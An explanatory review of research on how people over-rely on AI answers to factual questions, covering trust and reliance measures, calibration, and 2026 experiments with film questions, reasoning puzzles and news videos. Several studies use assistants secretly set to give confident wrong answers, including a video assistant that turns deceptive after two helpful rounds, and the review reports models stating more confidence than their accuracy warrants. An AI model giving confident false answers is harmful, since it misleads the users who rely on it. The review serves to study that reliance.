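# Over-reliance on AI advice in factual tasks: how people come to trust AI answers, and what happens after errors

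## Trust, reliance and calibration: what the terms mean and how they are measured

Over-reliance on AI advice means adopting an AI system's answer when that answer is wrong. For example, someone might ask a chatbot which of two rivers is longer and write down its wrong answer. The opposite error, under-reliance, means rejecting an AI answer that is right. A person who adopts the right answers and rejects the wrong ones shows appropriate reliance, which some researchers call calibrated reliance. Reliance is easiest to study with factual questions, because researchers can look up the right answers.

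Long before chatbots, engineers and psychologists studied how pilots and plant operators use automatic systems, and other psychologists studied how people take advice from each other. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) traces how these two lines of research met in experiments where an AI gives the advice. It reports that such experiments surged around 2020, mostly with systems that predict a label, and that only a few have since used large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. Much of this work concerns people who accept wrong answers without checking. Some of it concerns algorithm aversion, where people prefer a human's judgment to an algorithm's even though the algorithm performs better.

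### Trust is an attitude, reliance is an action

In *Trust in Automation* (2004), a review still cited for its definitions, Lee and See treat trust as an attitude, the belief that a system will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person could lose something. Researchers usually measure trust with a rating, using one question on a seven-point scale or a questionnaire of a dozen items. Reliance is what the person then does with an answer, mainly whether they adopt it. Lee and See use "misuse" for relying on automation when one should not, and "disuse" for rejecting automation that is capable of the task.

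People's ratings of a system often don't match how much they rely on it. In a 2003 experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues, described in *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2022), people rated some automated decision aids as more trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on all of them. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants rated an assistant's reliability at 2.5 out of 7 and still followed it on 61% of final trials. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) complained that AI was terrible at maths but used it anyway, because at two in the morning they had no one else to ask.

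Trust and reliance are still linked. In the fact-checking experiment of *Show me the evidence* (2026), people who trusted the system more also followed its advice more. The correlation was moderate (0.425), with trust ratings accounting for about 18% of the variation in how far people followed the AI. The kind of trust seems to matter too. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) compared versions of a chatbot that differed in warmth and in how far they tailored their replies to the user. Across the versions, 38–44% of participants changed their decision after the conversation. Of the kinds of trust analysed, only trust in the chatbot's competence predicted who relied on it. People with higher AI literacy also relied on it more.

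Trust in an AI can fall without reliance changing, partly because people may still think the AI is more likely to be right than they are. Suppose a person has a 50% chance of getting a question right alone and believes the AI is right 90% of the time. If a few visible errors lower that belief to 70%, the person's trust rating should fall, but adopting the AI's answer still looks like the better choice, so their behaviour need not change. Ibrahim and colleagues also mention saving time and reducing workload as reasons to rely on a system that have little to do with trusting it.

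Confusing trust with reliance makes studies harder to compare. Scharowski and colleagues discuss two experiments on explaining an algorithm's output. Lai and Tan reported that explanations raised trust, while Cheng and colleagues found no effect on trust. These results don't contradict each other, because Lai and Tan measured reliance, by counting how often people followed the algorithm, and Cheng and colleagues measured trust with a questionnaire.

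### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to favour a suggestion from an automated system and ignore contrary information, even when that information is correct. Researchers first studied it mainly in aviation, and later in medicine and other fields. They separate errors of commission, where a person acts on a wrong suggestion, from errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the system raised no alarm. In one experiment, every pilot who received a false automatic alert to shut down an engine did so, although the same pilots insisted in an interview that they would only have reduced the power. The common explanations are that checking takes effort and that people believe automated aids analyse information better than they do. Adopting a chatbot's wrong answer looks like an error of commission, but automation bias is only one possible cause. Someone who sensibly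 prefers a strong system's answer to their own weak guess will sometimes adopt a wrong answer without being biased.

### Counting adopted answers

The most direct measures of reliance are the percentages of the AI's right answers and of its wrong answers that a person adopts. A single agreement rate is much less useful. If an AI is right 80% of the time, a person who agrees with it 80% of the time might be adopting all of its right answers and none of its wrong ones, or might be rejecting a fifth of its answers at random.

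Agreement is also a flawed measure because people often agree with an AI when they already had the same answer in mind. Most experimenters therefore ask for an answer, show the AI's, then ask again. Raees and Papangelis (2026) found this two-step design in 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. It lets researchers calculate the "switch fraction", which is the share of initial disagreements in which the person switched to the AI's answer. "Relative AI reliance" is how often people switched when they were initially wrong and the AI was right. "Relative self-reliance" is how often people kept their answer when they were initially right and the AI was wrong.

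These choices affect what counts as over-reliance. If a person's first answer is wrong, the AI gives the same wrong answer, and the person keeps it, the simple count treats this as over-reliance because the final answer matches the AI's wrong answer. The switch-based count excludes the case because the person didn't change their answer. Two experimenters could therefore observe identical behaviour and publish different over-reliance rates. The two-step design is also a bit artificial, as few people write down their own answer before asking a chatbot.

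All of these counts are harder to apply to chatbots, because a long reply may be right in one sentence and wrong in the next. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that users can also accept one claim and doubt another over several turns of conversation. They suggest also recording what people do to verify an answer, such as clicking on its sources. Short questions with one checkable answer avoid most of these difficulties.

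### Weight on advice

For numerical estimates, researchers use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Say a person guesses that a river is 800 km long, the AI puts it at 1,200 km, and the person settles on 1,100 km. The weight is 300/400, or 0.75: the person moved three quarters of the way. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) gives the standard reading. A weight of 0 means no movement, 0.5 means splitting the difference and 1 means full adoption. Below 0 the person moved away from the advice, and above 1 they overshot it. (The appendix of Raees and Papangelis has the fraction upside down, which would mean dividing by zero whenever someone ignored the advice.)

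*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) notes that the ratio is unreliable when the advice is close to the first estimate. If the person had guessed 1,190 km and then changed to 1,210 km, the weight would be 2, though a change of 20 km may mean nothing. If the first guess equals the advice, the weight is undefined. For this reason, the 2021 experiments left out every case where the first guess and the advice were within 0.15 of each other on their scale.

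A high weight also doesn't in itself show good judgment, because the formula doesn't include the river's true length. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), on pathologists' use of AI, treats a weight of about 0.5 as generally rational when the advice is well meant and independent of the first estimate. That makes sense if the adviser and the person being advised are about equally accurate. More generally, *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* derives a weight of r/(1 + r), where r is the precision of the AI's estimate relative to the person's own. This gives a weight of 0.5 when the two are equally precise and 0.8 when the AI is four times as precise.

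### What ideal reliance would be

Someone deciding whether to adopt an AI's answer doesn't yet know if it is right, so they can't follow the rule "adopt right answers, reject wrong ones", even though it describes a good result. They can instead adopt the AI's answer when it is more likely to be right than their own, given what they can see. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) formalizes this with a rational chooser who sees the question, the person's own answer and the AI's answer, knows how often each tends to be right in such cases, and picks the one with the higher expected payoff. The reliance level is the probability of going with the AI when the two answers differ. In this framework, a person over-relies if their level is above the rational chooser's and under-relies if it is below. This differs from measuring over-reliance by counting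 adopted wrong answers. Someone who follows a very reliable AI on the one question it gets wrong has over-relied by that count, but has done nothing wrong by the rational standard.

They then split a person's shortfall into two parts. R is the rational chooser's expected score, and B is the person's actual score. R<sub>m</sub> is the best score possible when following the AI exactly as often as this person did. Δ is the rational chooser's gain over always following the human or always following the AI, whichever is better on average.

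reliance loss = (R − R<sub>m</sub>) / Δ

discrimination loss = (R<sub>m</sub> − B) / Δ

Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss from following it about the right number of times but on the wrong questions.

The split changed how some published results were interpreted. Bansal and colleagues gave people multiple-choice questions from a law-school admission test, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. They suspected that explanations had made people over-rely on the AI. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and agreed that people followed the AI more often than the rational chooser would, but found that this lowered their performance very little. Nearly all of the loss was discrimination loss. In Lai and Tan's experiment, where people had to spot fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even a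 rational chooser gained almost nothing from consulting the human answer, so the experiment can hardly show whether people are good at telling right AI answers from wrong ones.

The rational score is a ceiling against which to compare people, who don't know these probabilities and aren't expected to reach it. Fitting the chooser to the experiment's own data can overstate how well anyone could do, and Guo and colleagues describe their main estimate as an upper bound. They reached the same conclusions when they repeated the analysis with a coarser, more cautious version.

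### Two users

A hypothetical example shows why the two adoption rates should be read alongside the AI's accuracy. User A adopts 95% of the AI's right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. User B is warier and adopts 75% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones. Assume that users who reject a right answer always end up wrong, and that those who reject a wrong answer find the right one half the time.

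Suppose users A and B each answer 100 questions with help from an AI that is right on 80. User A adopts 76 of the 80 right answers, rejects 4 of the 20 wrong ones, and replaces 2 of those 4 with the correct answer, for a total of 78 correct. User B adopts 60 right answers, rejects 16 wrong ones, and replaces 8 of those with the correct answer, for a total of 68. If the AI is right on only 50 questions and both users adopt, reject and correct answers at the same rates as before, User B gets more right than User A.

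| AI's right answers out of 100 | User A | User B | Someone who adopts everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 78 | 68 | 80 |
| 60 | 61 | 61 | 60 |
| 50 | 52.5 | 57.5 | 50 |

B is far better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but still scores ten points lower with the better AI because B rejects a quarter of its many right answers. The two people would score the same with an AI that is right 60% of the time. That figure depends on how often people find the right answer after rejecting a wrong one. If they always did, as they would on a question with two options, it would rise to 75%.

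Less over-reliance is not always better, because reducing it can increase under-reliance. *Beyond Recommender* (2024) reports that an AI acting as devil's advocate had both effects, whether the AI performed well or badly. Experimenters who measure only one of the two would miss this trade-off, and many may do so. Raees and Papangelis found 13 studies that measured over-reliance and 8 that measured under-reliance.

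Experiments in which the AI is wrong at least half the time need careful reading for the same reason. Researchers use this design because an AI that is right on 95% of questions would make only one error in twenty, which leaves little to analyse. But anything that makes people reject more answers across the board could raise scores in such an experiment and lower them with a better AI. Recomputing the score from the two adoption rates at a realistic accuracy gives only a rough correction, because people may well behave differently with an AI that seldom fails. The best target is a user who accepts right answers as often as A and rejects wrong ones as often as B. That user would score 84 with the 80% AI. Designers hope to move people towards this target with transparency features, which are anything shown with an answer to help people judge it, such as an explanation, a source link or a confidence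 label.

### How often assistants are wrong, and how sure they sound

The accuracy of current assistants therefore matters, but it is hard to reduce to a single number. *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (Axios, May 2026) reported that AI tools might be inventing fewer facts, but that their remaining errors were harder to catch because they came in polished, confident language. It gave no error rate. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found that eleven models were right on 79% of questions. The other 21% is not a reliable error rate for a 2026 assistant, because the models date from 2024 and 2025, some are small, and two of the six question sets limited the possible score. In one, the models judged ready-made answers, about half of them false, which fixed the "accuracy" at 52%. In the other, they predicted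 a person's age at death, and even a perfect forecaster could have scored only 57%.

The true error rate on everyday factual questions is probably much lower than 21%, though it will vary with the questions, and a correct answer can still cite a wrong source. If an assistant answered 95 of 100 questions correctly, user A would score about 91 and user B about 73. User A would also accept four of the five wrong answers.

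To do better than A, a person needs some sign of which answers are doubtful. The system's own stated confidence is an obvious candidate. Model calibration is the match between that confidence and how often the system is right, so that answers given at 80% confidence turn out right 80% of the time. The usual summary is expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort the answers into bins by stated confidence, find the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of right answers, and average the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

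ECE = Σ (n<sub>m</sub> / N) × |accuracy<sub>m</sub> − confidence<sub>m</sub>|

Here n<sub>m</sub> is the number of answers in bin m and N is the total. Suppose a model gives 60 answers at 90% confidence and gets 48 right (80%), and gives 40 answers at 70% confidence and gets 30 right (75%). The gaps are 10 and 5 points, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. Overconfidence, which is average confidence minus average accuracy, is only 0.04 for the same model, because underconfidence in the second bin partly cancels overconfidence in the first.

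Michael and colleagues found that stated confidence averaged 88%, compared with 79% accuracy. The gap depended heavily on difficulty. When the models had to guess a person's age at death to within a year, they stated 34% confidence and had a 10% chance of being right. When they had to guess it to within 20 years, they stated 81% confidence and had a 92% chance. Stated confidence rose less than accuracy as the questions got easier, so it was most inflated on the hardest questions, where users most need a warning. The main concern is confident errors, which are wrong answers given with high stated confidence.

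A model can have a low expected calibration error (ECE) without helping users tell which answers to doubt. For example, a model that attached "80% sure" to every answer and was right 80% of the time would have an ECE of zero, even though its right and wrong answers would carry the same label.

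## Film questions and reasoning puzzles: how often people follow wrong answers

If an assistant sounds equally sure whether it is right or wrong, users have to catch its errors some other way, such as by remembering the answer, working it out or looking at the source. In 2026, researchers tested people on film questions they answered mostly from memory, puzzles they could work out, and news videos they could watch themselves. In every case, the researchers controlled when the AI was wrong. This makes over-reliance easy to produce and measure, but participants didn't know the researchers were controlling the errors, so it is less clear that they were wrong to trust the AI.

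### Six questions about films

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five online experiments on judgment suspension, which means declining to answer or saying "I don't know". All 3,132 participants got the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They typed their own answers and could leave any question blank. Some could also consult an AI model, StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash, though they never saw its name.

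The researchers chose these questions because the model got nearly all of them wrong. If the AI had been reliable, a drop in "I don't know" answers might only have meant that people were using it well. Language models are trained largely on text, and few people write online about which car a character in an Italian comedy drives. The model's answers to that question included a Fiat 500, a Fiat 600 and an Alfa Romeo, but the correct answer is a Toyota Aygo.

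In Study 1a, with 314 people, participants without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions and those with AI declined 6%. The live model failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so for Study 1b (310 people) the researchers stored three of its answers to each question and showed one at random. In that study, participants without AI declined 44% of the questions and those with AI declined 3%.

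The remaining studies used the same stored answers and had more than 800 people each. They added a payment rule for half of the participants, who earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for declining to answer. In Study 2 people also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. In Study 3 the researchers dropped that rating and reminded people of the payment rule at every question. In Study 4 the AI's answer appeared without people having to ask for it.

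| Study | Paid for accuracy | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% | not reported | not reported |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% | not reported | not reported |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
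| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

The share of people without AI who declined to answer was unusually low in Study 2, possibly because rating their confidence encouraged them to guess. Showing the advice automatically made little difference, which isn't surprising because unpaid participants in Study 3 had asked for it on an average of 5.3 of the six questions anyway.

Some people who declined to answer may not have wanted to make the effort. The researchers counted blank boxes, random typing and explicit statements of ignorance as judgment suspension. People also have little reason not to copy whatever is on the screen when a wrong answer carries no penalty. The paid groups are therefore a better test, and the gap there was almost as large.

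### Fewer right answers, more confidence

Across the unpaid groups in Studies 2 to 4, people without AI got 27.5% of the questions right and people with AI got 9.2%. Because the researchers assigned people to groups at random, the advice must have led people to get questions wrong that they would otherwise have got right. Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that people gave up answers they knew or could have worked out.

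Some of the 18-point drop may come from people losing lucky guesses rather than giving up what they knew. The answer key accepted "green" for a cartoon turtle, "a cat" for a character's pet and "a car" for the vehicle in the Italian comedy. Someone who had seen none of these films could guess all three. With the AI at hand, the same person might write "a Fiat 500" and score nothing. The paper doesn't break the scores down by question, so it is hard to tell how much of the drop comes from lost guesses.

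It also does not report how many final answers matched the AI's, but the scores give a rough idea. One of the 18 stored answers, that the turtle is green, was correct according to the answer key. Another, that the football team wears white with dark blue trim, would have earned credit if the participant wrote only "white". A person who copied every answer would therefore have scored between about 6% and 11%. The unpaid groups with AI scored between 7% and 11%, as one would expect if most people copied most of the time.

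In Study 2, unpaid participants without AI had an average confidence of 29.6 and got 28% right, so their confidence roughly matched their accuracy if we read the ratings as percentages. With AI, average confidence was 75.9 and only 10% of answers were right. People without AI left more questions blank, but that doesn't fully explain their lower confidence. Even if everyone who declined to answer had rated their confidence at zero, the average for the other answers would have been only about 36.

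This also suggests that people didn't copy the AI's answer just to fill the box, since they could have done that and still reported low confidence.

The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* (2026) presented results from different studies as if they came from one experiment: a fall in "I don't know" answers from 44% to 3%, a fall in accuracy from 27% to 9% and a rise in confidence from 30% to 76%. The first pair of figures is from Study 1b, the accuracy figures pool three later studies, and the confidence figures are from Study 2, where the rate of "I don't know" answers without AI was only 17%. The article also reported that pay raised "I don't know" answers from 3% to 8%, but this compares unpaid people in Study 1b with paid people in Study 3. Within Study 3, the rise was from 2% to 8%.

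### What paying for accuracy changed

Under the payment rule, answering is worthwhile only if you are more than 50% likely to be right, so pay should make people decline to answer more often. In Study 2 it made no clear difference. The researchers thought people might have forgotten about the money, which they had mentioned only once, at the start. With reminders in Study 3, pay raised the share who declined by 9 percentage points without AI and by 6 with it. In Study 4, pay again raised the share by 6 points with AI, but the increase without AI was too small to distinguish from chance.

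Pay also raised accuracy by 5 to 7 points among people with AI in all three studies, but among people without AI it helped only in Study 2. (One sentence in the paper's account of Study 4 reverses this, but the tables are clear.) Paid participants with AI did better partly because they asked for advice on fewer questions (4.9 instead of 5.4 in Study 2, and 4.5 instead of 5.3 in Study 3). In Study 4 the advice was always on screen, so paid participants must have overridden it more. Some may have searched the web, which the researchers didn't record, but this probably wasn't the main reason for the improvement, because pay didn't help people without AI in Studies 3 and 4.

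Despite this, people with AI still did much worse than people without it. In Study 3, paid participants with AI got 16% right and 76% wrong, which works out to an average loss of about 36 cents over six questions. Those without AI lost about 3 cents, and anyone who left every box blank would have lost nothing. Pay had no significant effect on confidence among people with AI (76 without pay, 74 with pay).

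Marcoccia and colleagues predicted before collecting data that pay would make people say "I don't know" more often, but that having AI would weaken this effect. They found no significant interaction of this kind in any of the three studies (p = 0.31, 0.51 and 0.78), and conclude that AI and pay acted largely independently.

I̶n̶dependence is a stronger conclusion than these tests support.

In Study 3, AI reduced the effect of pay by an estimated 3 points, but the margin of error runs from a reduction of about 11 points, which would eliminate the effect, to an increase of about 5. The tests also measure the effect in percentage points. In relative terms, pay had a larger effect with AI, where it more than quadrupled the share who declined (from 1.7% to 7.8%), than without AI, where it raised that share by less than a third.

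### Reasoning puzzles with an unreliable assistant

People answering film questions often had no way to tell that the AI was wrong. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used problems that people could check for themselves. Their three experiments, with 1,372 people in total, used seven items adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test. These are reasoning puzzles rather than factual questions, and each has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5, which they can check by adding up the prices.

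Participants could open a chat window with OpenAI's GPT-4o beside each puzzle. Hidden instructions made the model give the right answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong one on others, at random, always with a short, confident rationale. Shaw and Nave were looking for "cognitive surrender", their term for adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny.

In Study 1, 359 people worked on puzzles in a laboratory. Those with an AI chat window opened it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed right answers 92.7% of the time and wrong answers 79.8% of the time. People without AI solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Counting puzzles where they never opened the chat, people with AI solved 71.0% when the AI was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong.

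The widely cited 80% figure needs two qualifications. First, it covers only the puzzles on which people chose to consult the AI. Across all the puzzles for which the AI had a wrong answer, people followed it about 42% of the time. Second, many people would have given the same wrong answer without the AI. Shaw and Nave didn't ask for people's own answers before showing the AI's, so someone who already believed the ball cost 10 cents counts as having followed the AI. The 14-point drop in accuracy is a better measure of the harm.

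People did slightly better with this assistant than without it, even though it was wrong about half the time. They averaged 51% correct across the two kinds of puzzle, compared with 46% for people working alone. If people behaved the same way at other levels of AI accuracy, the assistant would have to be right on only about 36% of the puzzles for them to do as well with it as without it.

Access to the AI raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, and confidence didn't fall significantly among people who happened to get more wrong answers from it. People who rated AI as more trustworthy were more likely to follow its wrong answers, while people who did better on a short intelligence test were less likely to.

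Shaw and Nave infer surrender from people's final answers. They didn't observe how much thought people gave those answers, so they can't distinguish someone who checked the AI's reasoning and made the same mistake from someone who copied the answer without reading the reasoning. "Followed a wrong answer" is a safer description of what they measured.

### Time pressure, pay and feedback

In Study 2, about half of the 485 people had a 30-second limit for each puzzle. One puzzle, placed at random, came without the AI chat window. The time limit cut accuracy from 47% to 33% on that puzzle and from 52% to 39% on the puzzles with AI.

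People under time pressure opened the chat slightly less often than people with unlimited time, and they followed its wrong answers about as often (72% against 75%). Time pressure mainly made them worse at finding the right answer after rejecting a wrong one. In the pooled data, they rejected the AI's wrong answer and solved the puzzle themselves in only 6% of the cases where they had consulted it, about 12 points less often than people without the time limit. Correct AI answers could still compensate for the lack of time, as regular users under time pressure solved 71% of the puzzles when the AI was right.

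Study 3 combined pay with feedback. About half of its 450 participants earned 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. They followed wrong advice 58% of the time, compared with 80% in the control group. They also followed right advice slightly more often (92% against 88%), whereas general wariness would have lowered both rates.

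Because the same people got both the money and the feedback, the experiment can't show which of them helped. Feedback showed people that the AI makes mistakes, so they may have learned about the AI as well as tried harder. They were also better at the puzzles in general. On the puzzle without AI, they scored 64%, against 42% in the control group. When the AI was wrong, they scored 46%, against 31%. Wrong advice therefore left them about 19 points below their unaided score, compared with about 12 points in the control group. The difference between those gaps could be chance, but there is no sign that pay and feedback reduced the harm from wrong advice, relative to working alone.

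Other experiments on pay have had conflicting results, so it seems to reduce over-reliance in some settings, but not dependably. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) reports that new payment rules reduced over-reliance among 180 participants, although one version led people to game the rules instead of performing better. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a bonus for accuracy did not reduce raters' over-reliance or significantly raise their accuracy, and it weakened the benefit they got from AI assistance.

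### A video assistant that starts to deceive

People can also check answers to factual questions if the source is close at hand. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026), Møller, Bassignana and colleagues gave 917 people three rounds of three questions about the Louvre robbery, the Olympic Games and the Titan submersible. Each round came with three short news videos that contained the answers. Some participants had only the videos. Others also had an assistant based on Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which had processed the same videos. For one group, the assistant was helpful for two rounds and then, without warning, gave plausible wrong answers in the third. Its accuracy fell from 90–97% to about 10%.

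The researchers tracked whether people had watched the part of the video that contained the answer. Among those who hadn't, accuracy on the longer videos was about 50% without AI, 85% with the helpful assistant and roughly 20% with the deceptive one. Among those who had, the deceptive assistant lowered accuracy by only 5 to 9 points. This comparison probably overstates the benefit of checking a little, because people chose whether to watch, and those who did may already have been more careful. Average confidence stayed around 4.5 out of 5 in every condition.

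A few people became suspicious. On short videos, people with the deceptive assistant asked the AI and then watched the relevant part of the video for 15.7% of questions, compared with 7.9% for people whose assistant stayed helpful. On long videos, the figures were 13.8% and 9.9%, but the deceived group had already checked 13.3% of the time in the first round, so there is little sign that the false answers led them to check more. For about half of the questions on long videos, people in the deceived group asked the AI and never opened the video that held the answer.

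Møller and colleagues call participants' steady confidence alarming, but note that two rounds of good help had built up their trust. Participants over-relied on the assistant in the third round, but it is hard to say what they should have done differently. They had seen it answer six questions, mostly correctly, so high confidence in the seventh answer was reasonable. They had no reason to expect an error, and checking a video of several minutes to catch one would have been a poor use of time.

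### Is it reasonable to follow a usually reliable adviser?

The same objection applies to the film experiments. Marcoccia and colleagues reply that their AI was almost always wrong, so the disappearance of "I don't know" can't be sensible delegation to a reliable tool. But participants couldn't know that the researchers had picked questions on which the AI would fail, so they had to go by their experience of other assistants. Someone with a 28% chance of being right alone does better to copy an AI that they expect to be right more often than that. Under the payment rule, they should answer instead of declining if they think the AI has more than a 50% chance of being right. Given what they knew, many participants may have chosen rationally, even though deferring to the AI hurt them.

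Expecting the AI to be right would often have been correct with newer models. In July 2026 the researchers put the six questions to three of them and published their replies. By the researchers' answer key, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each got five right. Claude Sonnet 4.6 clearly got three, and on the pirate ship in *Asterix and Obelix* it answered that the figurehead changes from book to book. None of them identified the car in the Italian comedy, though Claude at least named a Toyota. A participant who copied everything from GPT-5.5 would have scored 83%, about three times what people managed alone, by behaving as participants did with Step 3.5 Flash.

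There is still some evidence that people were careless. A 10-cent payment made them consult the AI less and get more answers right, which should not have happened if they had consulted it only because they thought it was the best source. At least a few had doubts or memories that they didn't use until they were offered money. Marcoccia and colleagues similarly say that AI changes people's willingness to use their own judgment, not their capacity to do so. But the payment's effect was only 5 to 7 points, so carelessness can account for at most a small part of the over-reliance.

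The puzzles are stronger evidence of over-reliance than the film questions, because people could have caught the errors with a little arithmetic. Even there, Shaw and Nave write that surrender is "not inherently irrational", since deferring to a more accurate system can be the best policy. In a Wharton Executive Education (2026) article on their work, Nave says he wants systems that help when they are right and do no harm when they are wrong. A system can't meet that standard if people follow its wrong answers without checking them.

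Marcoccia and colleagues say it is untested whether an AI that is usually right would reduce "I don't know" answers as much. If it did, most of the answers people gave instead would be correct, and the harm would come from the few questions where the AI was wrong and people no longer noticed that they didn't know.

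## Checking a chatbot with web search at hand: who verifies and who does not

Most people who ask a chatbot a factual question could look up the answer in another browser tab. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people a chatbot and a web search button, and recorded which pages they opened. Most participants looked things up, but they were no more likely to do so when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right.

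### Six questions with conflicting sources

Participants answered six multiple-choice questions with four options each. A chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 automatically answered every question, with links, and participants had to wait ten seconds before they could move on. For each person, the chatbot was right on three randomly chosen questions and wrong on the other three. Participants could send it follow-up messages, click a button that opened Google results for the question, or use any other website or chatbot. A browser extension logged the address of each page they visited, but not what they read there.

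Yazan and colleagues planned to use questions that two AI models had both failed on a public comparison site, but found that current models could answer most of them. They kept one and wrote the other five, choosing facts on which sources disagree. For example, they asked which non-primate animals were the first shown to recognize themselves in a mirror. Their answer is bottlenose dolphins, from a 2001 study, but many websites name Asian elephants because of a better-known 2006 study.

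Some of these answers are debatable, so a person could search carefully and still be marked wrong. Yazan and colleagues accept 2009 (France) as the year in which a country first recognized internet access as a basic human right. They reject 2000 (Estonia) on the grounds that Estonia created a legal basis for access without calling it a basic human right. Participants did worst on this question. On another question, about plant diversity in South America, Wikipedia supported the answer that the researchers counted as wrong.

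According to estimates derived from the regression models, participants adopted roughly two-thirds of the chatbot's right answers and a little under half of its wrong ones. When the chatbot was wrong, they found the right answer only about a quarter of the time, no better than picking one of the four options at random. Overall, they got about half of the questions right, which is about as well as they would have done by copying the chatbot every time.

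Yazan and colleagues conclude that being able to check facts doesn't eliminate over-reliance or under-reliance. This is true, but any over-reliance at all would confirm it. Because everyone in the experiment had web search, the experiment can't show how much over-reliance search prevented.

The participants were also probably more careful than ordinary users. Most people who started the survey quit when they learned they had to install the extension. The researchers then removed anyone whose answers matched the chatbot's on all six questions and who finished in under five minutes. Those people may have been rushing to get paid, but someone who trusts chatbots completely would behave the same way.

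### People who always check and people who never do

Eighty-two people opened at least one ordinary web page (excluding chatbots and AI summaries) on every question, and 63 never opened any. Only 54 opened one on some questions but not others. After accounting for trust and other measured factors, the researchers attributed about 90% of the remaining variation in whether people opened a web page to differences between people and essentially none to differences between questions, on the scale their model uses.

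People describe themselves as more selective about checking than they were in their use of web pages. When asked afterwards how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, 115 said they checked in some circumstances, more than twice the number whose use of web pages varied. Some of the 115 may have varied their use of AI tools instead. One participant admitted that they use ChatGPT all day and so "kind of blindly trust it".

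The table separates what the researchers assigned at random from what they only measured. It gives odds ratios, where 1 means no difference and 2 means the odds double. For the two ratings, the odds ratio compares people whose ratings differ by one standard deviation.

| | How it was set | Opening a web page | Agreeing with a wrong answer | Agreeing with a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot's answer was right | At random | 1.0 | – | – |
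| Chatbot was warm | At random | 0.6 (not significant) | 2.1 | 1.9 (p = 0.057) |
| Trust in chatbots | Rated after the task | 0.07 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Question seemed hard for the chatbot | Rated after each answer | 1.5 | 0.15 | 0.2 |

The top row may be the most important result. The researchers chose at random which answers would be wrong, so it is good evidence that errors did not in themselves prompt people to look further. It's hard to see how they could have, since the wrong answers were plausible and people rated their familiarity with the topics at about 2 out of 7. Someone who can't tell which answers are doubtful has little basis for deciding whether to check, other than general habit.

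Trust was the strongest predictor of checking. People who trusted chatbots more were far less likely to open a web page and more likely to send the chatbot a follow-up message. Yazan and colleagues treat this trust as an attitude people brought with them. But participants filled in the trust questionnaire at the end, after those who checked had a chance to catch the chatbot's mistakes. Low trust could therefore be a result of checking as well as a cause of it. It was probably both, and the data can't show how much each effect contributed.

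The difficulty ratings have the same problem. Participants who thought a question was hard for the chatbot were much less likely to agree with its answer, whether or not it was right. Yazan and colleagues take this as a sign that people misjudge what chatbots can do. However, participants gave the rating after answering, so their disagreement with the chatbot could partly have caused it. Anyone who had just found a website contradicting the chatbot had a good reason to call the question hard for it.

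### Why a second AI source predicted accuracy

Participants who visited more AI pages, such as another chatbot or an AI summary of search results, got more questions right. The number of ordinary web pages they visited made no difference. Yazan and colleagues therefore suggest that checking with another AI tool can be an alternative to web search.

Yazan and colleagues' own follow-up analysis gives a reason to doubt their advice. Suppose Ana usually opens two AI pages per question and Ben opens none. Ana might outscore Ben because the pages gave her the right answers, or because she is better at this sort of task. If the pages helped, Ana should also do better on questions where she opened more of them than usual. Yazan and colleagues found that people who usually opened more AI pages did better than people who opened fewer (p < 0.001), but found no difference when the same person opened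 more pages than usual (an estimate of 0.00, p = 0.98). This suggests that consulting one more AI tool does little, even though people who consult several do well.

The within-person comparison isn't conclusive either, because people may open more pages when they are stuck, which could hide a real benefit. In addition, the link between AI pages and accuracy was significant only when the chatbot had been right. A second AI may have reassured people about right answers, and so reduced under-reliance, without helping them catch errors. The researchers had chosen questions that chatbots and AI summaries tend to get wrong, so a second AI could easily have repeated the first one's mistake.

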